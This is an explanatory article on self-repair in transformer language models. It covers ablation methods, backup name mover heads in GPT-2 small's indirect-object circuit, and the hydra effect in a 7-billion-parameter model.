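# Redundant circuits, backup attention heads and self-repair in transformers

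## What it means to delete part of a transformer

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a neural network's output after someone disables one of its internal parts. Researchers have observed it in transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. When they delete an attention head or a whole layer from a trained model, much of the behaviour that part supported survives, because later parts change what they contribute. This matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which components of a network do what, because one of its basic tests is to delete a component and see what breaks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) points out that compensation elsewhere can hide the loss of a component that other measures identify as critical. A model in ordinary use never loses a head, so it is not obvious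 why training would produce this compensation.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the final scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer in turn computes an output from these vectors and adds it to the vector at each token position, rather than overwriting what was there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

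Attention heads move information from one token position to another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". A head at the word "in" has separate weights for two operations. Its query-key part compares "in" with every position up to that point and sets how much attention each one gets; most of it might go to "Colosseum". Its output-value part determines what information the head takes from a position and what vector it then adds at "in", perhaps one that favours "Rome". The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one without changing the outputs of the others in that layer. The rest of the model consists of MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or blocks of ordinary artificial neurons). They process each position separately.

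After the last layer comes the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. The model then multiplies the result by a matrix to obtain one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, exploit the fact that this makes each score a sum. Write *e* for the original token vector, *a* and *m* for what the attention and MLP parts of each layer *l* add, σ for the normalising number, and *w* for the direction that favours a given token. Then

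$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e + \sum_{l}(a_l + m_l)\Big)\cdot w$$

As long as σ stays fixed, each component contributes a separate share of the score. An ablation can also change σ, which makes all the shares grow or shrink together. Many experiments report a logit difference instead of a single logit. This is the score for the right token minus the score for a specific wrong one, such as "Rome" minus "Paris", so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

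### Circuits and ablations

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the claim is usually that these components are sufficient for the behaviour, and a smaller set may also be sufficient. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. They also found the first backup heads, which contribute little until the heads that usually do the job are deleted.

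Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else while the rest of the model runs. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) stresses. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector on every input. The later layers were trained with that vector present, so zero ablation gives them a residual stream unlike any they have processed before. Some of the resulting damage then comes from the unfamiliar input and has little to do with the head's function.

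Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", stores a head's output, and inserts it into the run on "The Colosseum is in". The effect depends on which other input is used, so researchers average the effects over several. This differs from inserting the average output once, because the later layers respond nonlinearly.

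Both methods keep the model closer to its normal operation and delete less than zero ablation does, because they remove only the information that varies across the dataset. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre removes the identity of the landmark, but a head that raises the scores of all city names appears to have no effect in this test, since it does the same for either prompt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that affect the outcome of such interventions and that authors often leave unstated: the replacement value, the metric, and the reference distribution, which is the set of inputs used to produce the replacement.

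### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Rome" with all other components held fixed. This is its direct effect. The total effect is how far the logit falls when a researcher ablates the head and lets everything after it recompute. If no later component depended on the head, the total effect would also be 2.0. Suppose it is only 0.6. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that changes in later components make up, here 1.4 out of 2.0. Because the logit is a sum of contributions, the researcher can find the components responsible by checking which ones add more than they did before the ablation.

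The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An early head may add almost nothing to the score itself but have a large total effect because it supplies information that later heads need. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of the model they studied. The 1.4 in the example is therefore a net figure, and some later components may have made up more than that while others got worse.

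Researchers often conflate three arrangements that can let a behaviour survive when a component is deleted. A spare copy does the same work as that component, whether or not the component has been deleted. A backup head contributes little in the intact model and more once the usual head is gone. A counterweight opposes an earlier signal in the intact model, in proportion to that signal, so the opposition disappears when the signal does. Researchers call this opposition erasure, and its weakening after an ablation anti-erasure. The table gives invented numbers for each case, with a head that adds 2.0 before ablation and nothing after it.

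| Other component | Adds in intact model | Adds after ablation | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Backup head | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Counterweight | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With a spare copy, the score drops by the full 2.0, so there is no self-repair. The model may still answer "Rome", because the remaining copy keeps "Rome" ahead of "Paris". The backup head and the counterweight both lead to a drop of 0.6, although only the backup head started doing something it had not been doing before. The ablated head's direct and total effects are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what the other component was adding before the ablation.

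Before anyone had described self-repair in language models, it already seemed possible that some components routinely counteract what others write. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and attention heads that attend mostly to the current token and write back something like the negative of what they read. They suggested that these components free up space in the residual stream for other uses.

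### Deletion experiments before 2022

The early evidence came from image recognition. Residual networks also add each block's output to a running total, so a researcher can skip a block and leave the rest connected. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a residual network with 54 blocks (110 layers) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. They then removed one block at a time, without retraining, and did the same with the layers of a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Removing any layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. In the residual network, removing a block that shrinks the image's resolution made a modest difference, and removing any other block had no noticeable effect. A 200-layer residual network for the larger ImageNet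 collection behaved much the same way.

Veit and colleagues explained this by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so *n* blocks give 2<sup>n</sup> paths from input to output, and deleting a block removes half of them. VGG has a single path, so any deletion breaks it. When they deleted ten of the 54 blocks at random, about one path in a thousand remained and the error rate was around 20 per cent. They call this a slight drop in performance, though the intact network's error was 6.1 per cent, roughly a third as high. With twenty blocks deleted, performance fell severely. Because the error rose smoothly, they likened the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined output gets only slightly worse when one is removed. They also tested a network trained with stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training, and found it only slightly more resilient,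 so the resilience evidently didn't depend on training with missing blocks.

Within months, *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposed a rival account, in which an early block produces a noisy estimate of a feature and the next few blocks refine it. On this account, skipping a block leaves a rougher estimate that the rest of the network can still use.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zero-ablated attention heads at test time in two models. One translated English into French and had six layers, with 16 heads per layer in each of three kinds of attention. The other was BERT, a 2018 Google model with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the self-attention of the translation model's encoder, the half that processes the English sentence,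 only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed alone, and removing four of those eight improved it. Michel and colleagues also removed all but the best head from individual layers. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last layer of attention from the French output back to the English input, it lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by more than 13 points from 36.

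Heads that could be removed one at a time with little harm could not all be removed together. Starting with the least important heads, Michel and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent from the translation model and 40 per cent from BERT before performance noticeably suffered, and after that it dropped sharply. This result fits the idea that heads cover for each other, but it fits equally well if many heads each contribute a little and the small losses add up.

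### Layer removal in current models

Later work repeated the deletions in language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial in the model tested. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer, where performance collapsed.

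More recent results show greater damage from removing layers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The study treated layers in pairs, which gave 14 to 20 groups per model, and tried removing every combination up to a limit of four or six groups. Each model had three to five critical groups, usually the earliest, and removing any one of them alone more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Even the best choice of eight layers to drop from the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6. Among the non-critical groups, removing two close together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and the excess faded over a distance of a few layers. The excess persisted under a form of mean ablation,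 so it is not merely an artifact of skipping layers. Neighbouring layers apparently share work, though this result does not show whether they do so all the time or only when one is missing.

How much deletion a model tolerates also depends on the task, so a layer that looks redundant on one benchmark may be needed for something that benchmark doesn't test. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B and found that accuracy fell gradually on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that require long chains of reasoning, accuracy was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing certain single layers from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B damaged even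 one-digit arithmetic, while summarisation mostly held up.

### Why survival did not show compensation

Veit and colleagues measured classification error, and Michel and colleagues measured BLEU and accuracy. These metrics describe the whole model's output after a deletion, so they capture only total effects. In the numerical example, the experimenters could have measured the 0.6 but would have had no estimate of the 2.0, so they could not have known there was a difference of 1.4 to explain. A small total effect might mean that a backup had compensated for the deletion. It could equally mean that a component opposing the deleted one had reduced its output, that a spare copy had been there all along, or that the deleted component had never done much for the task.

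Accuracy is also a coarse measure for this purpose. If an image classifier's score for "cat" falls from 9 to 5 and the next-highest score is 3, the classifier still answers "cat" and its measured accuracy does not change, even though nothing compensated for any of the loss.

The ensemble account did not predict compensation either. Veit and colleagues concluded that paths through the network do not strongly depend on one another, so removing one path should leave the contributions of the others largely unchanged. Lad and colleagues later cited self-repair in support of the ensemble view, but it fits that view awkwardly, because a component that contributes more after another one fails is by definition responding to the failure.

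A record of each later component's output before and after the ablation was missing. McGrath and colleagues made the same point about earlier ablation studies, that measuring the total effect is not enough without examining what changed downstream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) applies this kind of measurement to whole layers by skipping one and tracking how the computations of all the following layers change. Nearly every layer seems to matter for the model's next token, but the layers in the second half depend very little on each other. If so, most of them work much as before when one is skipped, and a good part of the tolerance at that depth is probably passive.

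## Backup heads in GPT-2 small, 2022

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while trying to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is the subject. One can solve it by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

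They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names from a list of 100, and let either person come first in the opening clause. Their main measure was the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, a gap that makes one token about 35 times as probable as another. The model scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

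### How the circuit picks "Mary"

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before. Induction heads produce the same signal indirectly, using the output of previous-token heads, which have already recorded at the word "went" that "John" came just before it. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went" because it follows an earlier "John".

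The model has to make its prediction at the last word, "to". There, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the information about the repetition. This changes the queries of the name mover heads, so they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Name mover heads raise the score of whichever name they attend to, and on average 59 per cent of their attention goes to the indirect object.

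To check the role of the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. This let them separate two signals: which name occurs twice, and where its first occurrence is. Let *p* be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's position. Let *t* be 1 if the name signal is correct, −1 if it gives the other name, and 0 if it gives an unrelated name. The results fit

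$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline. Position matters more than identity. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge the prediction, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a negative head in the larger GPT-2 medium that attends only to the second "John". Lowering that name's score helps the model get the answer right, so not all negative heads can be hedging.

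| Class | Heads | Acts at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Signals that "John" occurred earlier |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Gives the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
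| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Supports "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The list includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. Later research still refers to it, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) groups the heads the same way.

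Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching. They ran the model on a task sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, where no name occurs twice. They then reran the task sentence with one head's output replaced by its output from the second run, held all the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the logit difference. This change is close to the head's direct effect, but it also includes any response from the MLP layers. Only a few heads had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. Wang and colleagues then used the same method to find which earlier heads influence the name movers, and continued tracing influences back through the sentence.

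If the model relies on repetition, as their account holds, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause cut the average logit difference to 1.23, and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead did not hurt performance.

### Deleting all three name movers

Most classes contained several heads that seemed to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any copies by knocking out all three name movers at once. These heads appeared to write the answer, but knocking them out reduced the logit difference by only about 5 per cent, or roughly 0.2.

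A badly chosen ablation can produce a result like this by accident, as happened earlier in the project. According to the paper's companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, the team first replaced each head's output with its average over sentences from the task itself. Every such sentence repeats a name, so the average output of the duplicate-token heads still carried the information that a name had occurred twice. Knocking out those heads had little effect, so they wrongly looked dispensable. For the published experiments, the team took averages over sentences with three unrelated names. A name mover's average output over those sentences should not favour "Mary" over "John", so this problem cannot explain the 5 per cent.

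Wang and colleagues then ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that had added only slightly to the logit difference were now its main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, a selection they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads.

These eight heads behave in four ways in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble the name movers but appear weaker. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and favours that name. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", but its effect is unclear because the main text describes it as copying the name, while the appendix describes it as writing "negatively", which could mean that it lowers the name's score.

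Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have responded to the knockout. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes, they are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so changes to those name movers cannot reach them. The third name mover, 10.0, is one layer later. The outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 must therefore have stayed the same, though their measured effects could still have grown through changes in later MLP layers or the final normalisation. The four backups in layer 10 could respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0, and only the two in layer 11 could respond to all three.

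The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and 10.7 even began to raise it. The net 5 per cent loss therefore reflects weaker suppression by these heads as well as stronger support from the backups. Researchers later attributed 10.7's negative effect to copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word that earlier heads have promoted. If 10.7 only counteracted the name movers, its effect should have shrunk to about zero. The change of sign may mean that it was now suppressing "John" instead.

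### A replication in 2026

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout while testing a method for finding backup heads. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11 per cent, which is about twice the original figure. However, they used zero ablation, whereas Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation. They also used a single template with the names in one order, and 96 sentences for each of four random seeds. This narrower choice of sentences presumably explains why the starting point of 2.57 was lower than in the original experiment, since that figure comes from the intact model and does not depend on the ablation method.

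The replication also gives totals for what different groups of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers deleted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The name movers had a combined direct effect of 2.52 and a total effect of 0.28, so self-repair made up for 2.24, or nearly nine-tenths, of the loss. Gong and colleagues' own figures show that slightly more of the increase came from the other 133 heads than from the eight backups, which they credit with the compensation. Together, those 133 heads went from making the right answer less likely to making it more likely. Much of this change may have come from the two negative name movers among them, which reduced the right answer's likelihood by less than before.

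When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers' outputs in steps of 25 per cent, the backups' outputs grew steadily, and were about 15 per cent larger than normal once the name movers' outputs were removed entirely. The backups' contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Head 10.6's contribution, for example, rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Since the outputs grew so little, most of the increase in contribution probably came from a change in what the backups wrote.

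### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Tests on the intact model can miss backup heads, which is a problem for anyone who claims to have found the circuit for a behaviour. In response, Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for a circuit. *F(M)* is the average logit difference of the full model *M*, and *F(C)* is that of the circuit *C* when every head outside it is knocked out and the MLP layers are left in place.

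Faithfulness requires *F(C)* to be close to *F(M)*. The 26 heads scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, retaining 87 per cent of its performance.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical but separate circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂. Both run on every input, and the model combines their outputs with an OR operation, so it gets the answer right if either circuit does. A researcher who has found only *C*₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit but has missed half of what the model uses. Neither circuit changes its behavior when the other is missing, so the two are redundant copies rather than a main circuit and a backup.

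Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both suffer the same damage. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where *C* ∖ *K* means the circuit without *K*. In the OR example, let the proposed circuit be *C*₁ and delete all of it. The circuit now has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through *C*₂. The score is large, which reveals that something was missing from the description.

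Minimality guards against the opposite error of including heads that do nothing. For each head *v* in the circuit, there must be some set *K* such that removing *v* makes a difference once *K* has gone:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

should be large. Suppose the proposed circuit now contains both *C*₁ and *C*₂. Removing one part of *C*₁ changes nothing, because *C*₂ still gives the answer. If the researcher deletes *C*₂ first, however, every part of *C*₁ becomes essential. The criterion therefore allows a circuit to include redundant parts, provided that each one matters in some damaged state.

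Faithfulness was a poor test of whether a circuit included the backup heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores for the full circuit, whereas the simpler circuit did visibly worse. The third method, a greedy search, built up damaging combinations one head at a time. It found sets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). One set consisted of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous-token head 2.2. Wang and colleagues could not say what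 such mixed sets had in common. The simpler circuit did about as badly on the greedy search. Adding the backup heads had fixed the failure they knew about, but the circuit evidently still had others.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some barely. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 accounted for only 0.04 each, just over 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference. In a separate comparison, with 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so later heads in the circuit more than made up for its loss. Removing six of the backup heads one after another then lowered it to 0.81. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from removing 11.2, the head that favours "John" in the intact model.

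Later tests cast doubt on the 87 per cent faithfulness figure. The circuit is a claim about connections between heads, but the original test knocked out whole heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* knocked out connections instead and found a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit produced a larger logit difference than the full model. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so a good average hid many cases in which the circuit did not match the model. One of the original authors later tried causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces internal values with values from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies the swap should not matter. In a comment on the companion post, the author reports that the circuit retained about 50 per cent of the logit difference.

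### Dropout, or other work for the same heads

Wang and colleagues suggested that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. Backups would help a network trained this way to keep working when some of its parts fail. Wang and colleagues did not test this idea, but McGrath and colleagues did the following year, using a model trained without dropout.

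A footnote in the same paper suggests a different explanation. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, since a second module that does exactly what the first does adds nothing. But they considered redundancy more likely to appear when researchers study only a narrow part of a model's training data. For example, two heads might both copy people's names, while one also copies place names and the other also completes repeated phrases. They would be interchangeable in sentences about Mary and John, but neither could replace the other across all the training data.

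If dropout is responsible, models trained without it should show little or no compensation. If the footnote is right, the backups should regularly help with predictions on other text, and there is some evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once, so that the model could predict the second half by copying from the first. Most of the name movers and backups helped to predict the next token in these sequences too.

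Other studies also found that heads of this kind have several uses. Merullo and colleagues reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the one the model uses for a different task, naming the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important for at least one task, 25 ranked among them for both. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) analysed the model's weights without running it on any text. Their method identified the known name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations. It also found further functions for all the previously identified heads.

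Usefulness on other tasks would explain why training kept the backup heads, but not why they contribute more to this task when the name movers are missing. A head that is useful elsewhere could have kept making the same small contribution to this task.

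## The hydra effect in a larger model, 2023

Wang and colleagues did not know whether compensation happened beyond one task in one small model. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to the same question because they wanted to automate ablation studies. An algorithm would remove components one after another and map the network from the resulting damage. This led them to examine how the rest of the network changes after each removal.

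Their model has 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as GPT-2 small. It uses the architecture and training set-up of Chinchilla, a larger model described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), but with less training data to suit its smaller size. The prompts come from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. McGrath and colleagues mistakenly credit it to Wang and colleagues. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts. The full collection has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

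### Two measures that should have agreed

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of every attention and MLP layer by its direct effect and its total effect. For the direct effect, they held the normalising number σ at its value from the ordinary run. Both measures used the score of the intact model's most likely token minus the average score over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any change that raises or lowers all scores equally.

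"The Hydra Effect" used resample ablation, replacing a layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts and averaging the effects. Results varied widely between single replacements, but on average the replacements brought the ablated layer's own contribution close to zero, as intended.

McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and for most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, since deleting a layer removes its own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers, so ranking layers by the damage from deleting them would give a very different order from ranking them by their own contributions to the score.

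To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of each later layer before and after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the predicted token than it had in the intact model. They called this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They acknowledge in a footnote that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the replacement is usually incomplete.

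The other later attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before. This may be because they did not use the output of layer 18, or because layer 20 replaced the information they needed as well as restoring the score. McGrath and colleagues point out that telling these possibilities apart would require ablating several layers at once.

Many of the later MLP layers lowered the score of the predicted token in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues interpreted this as erasure that weakened once the attention layer's contribution was gone.

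### Two toy circuits

McGrath and colleagues illustrated the two kinds of response with a pair of very small circuits. An input *u* sets the value of a component *x*, so that *x* = *u* in the intact circuit. A later component *f* can respond to both, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

In the erasure circuit, *f* = −*x*. In the self-repair circuit, *f* is 0 if *x* equals *u*, and *f* is *u* otherwise. The table shows what happens when *u* is 2 and a researcher ablates *x* by setting it to 0.

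| Circuit | State | *x* | *f* | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure | *x* ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair | *x* ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both circuits, *x* has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that *x* does nothing. Only the self-repair circuit preserves the answer, because it outputs 2 with or without *x*. The erasure circuit outputs 0 whatever the input is, so its output contains no answer even when *x* is intact.

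The circuits also need different information. The erasing component only has to read *x* to cancel it, but the repairing component has to produce *u* when *x* is missing, so it needs some other route to the input. In the Honus Wagner prompt, a later attention layer could get that route by attending to the name itself.

Real components may not match either circuit exactly. The counterweight in the earlier numerical example cancelled 1.4 out of 2.0, which weakened the intact model's answer without removing it. The self-repair circuit is also unrealistic because halving *x*, from 2 to 1, switches *f* on fully and raises the output to 3, more than the intact circuit produces. Deleting *x* completely cannot show whether a real component switches on like this or responds gradually. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* raised this problem three years later.

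### The compensatory effect

To extend the comparison to all layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues defined the compensatory effect. This is the sum of the changes in direct effect across everything that comes after the ablated layer. Write *D*(*c*) for the direct effect of a component *c*, and Δ*D*(*c*) for its value after the ablation minus its value before. If the ablation hits the attention part of layer *k* in a model with *L* layers, then

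$$CE_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\Delta D(a_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\Delta D(m_l)$$

Here *a*<sub>*l*</sub> and *m*<sub>*l*</sub> are the attention and MLP outputs of layer *l*. The second sum starts one layer earlier because the MLP in layer *k* comes after the attention in the same layer, so ablating the attention can change the MLP's output. If the researcher ablates the MLP instead, both sums start at *k* + 1.

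Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention layer 18 adds 2.0 to the score for "baseball". Ablating it raises attention layer 20's contribution by 0.8, from 0.3 to 1.1, and the later MLP layers' combined contribution by 0.6, from −0.9 to −0.3. The compensatory effect is 1.4, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. Any change in σ would also alter the score, but the formula has no separate term for it.

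The formula adds the two kinds of response together. In the example, 0.8 comes from a layer contributing more and 0.6 from layers opposing less. Both toy circuits have a compensatory effect of 2, so we can tell them apart only by looking at the separate terms and their values before the ablation.

### Results across 32 layers

McGrath and colleagues computed these quantities for every prompt and every layer, about 77,000 combinations in all. For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the layer's direct effect on a prompt to the compensatory effect of ablating it on that prompt.

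The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect on the final score, so later layers have little to make up for. The last layers have few or no layers after them that could compensate. The relationship was strong in the layers between and peaked at layer 23, where the line explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation across prompts.

That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the damage was repaired. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100 per cent of the variance even though 90 per cent of the damage remained. The amount repaired depends on the slope of the line. A slope of 1 would mean full compensation, and the slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. McGrath and colleagues estimate that at the middle layers, where the response was strongest,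 the model recovered about 70 per cent of the score lost from removing a layer's direct effect.

The source of the compensation changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for much more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor of the total, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. In both of the paper's worked examples, attention layer 20 compensated. Ablating a layer only affects later layers, so layer 20 could not have responded to the loss of layer 22 or 23, which may partly explain the shift.

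The paper attributes the 92 per cent to the hydra effect, but its breakdown by depth does not support that if the term means a later attention layer contributing more, which hardly happened at layer 23. The 70 per cent figure also combines the two responses, and McGrath and colleagues do not say how much came from each. Their results establish that later layers offset most of the lost score at these depths, but a good part of this came from layers that had already been lowering the score and now lowered it less.

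The straight-line fit doesn't help distinguish the two toy circuits either. If *u* varies from prompt to prompt, the compensatory effect equals the direct effect in both circuits, so both would produce a perfect line with a slope of 1.

Compensation can make circuits harder to find, because the model may compensate most for the loss of the components that contribute most. An algorithm that selects components by measuring their total effects could rank these too low. McGrath and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that compensation was usually incomplete, which leaves a signal for the algorithm to detect. Researchers can't use 70 per cent as a correction factor elsewhere, however, because Rushing and Nanda later found that the amount of repair varies too much between heads and between prompts.

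Erasure also complicates the common practice of inferring a layer's role from its direct effect alone. If an attention layer adds 2.0 to a token's score and later MLP layers reliably remove most of it, the 2.0 overstates the layer's contribution to the final answer. The MLP neurons responsible may be hard to describe in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's intermediate prediction rather than to anything particular in the prompt.

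### What the result says about dropout

DeepMind trained this model without dropout and without stochastic depth or any other method that skips layers. The model had therefore never run with missing parts during training, yet it compensated for them. Compensation therefore does not require dropout.

McGrath and colleagues go further and write that they disprove the explanation Wang and colleagues proposed. However, that explanation was about GPT-2 small, which was trained with dropout. Dropout could have produced or strengthened the backup heads there, while something else produced the compensation in the DeepMind model. Measuring dropout's influence would require training two models that differ only in dropout and comparing how much each one compensates, but McGrath and colleagues studied a single model.

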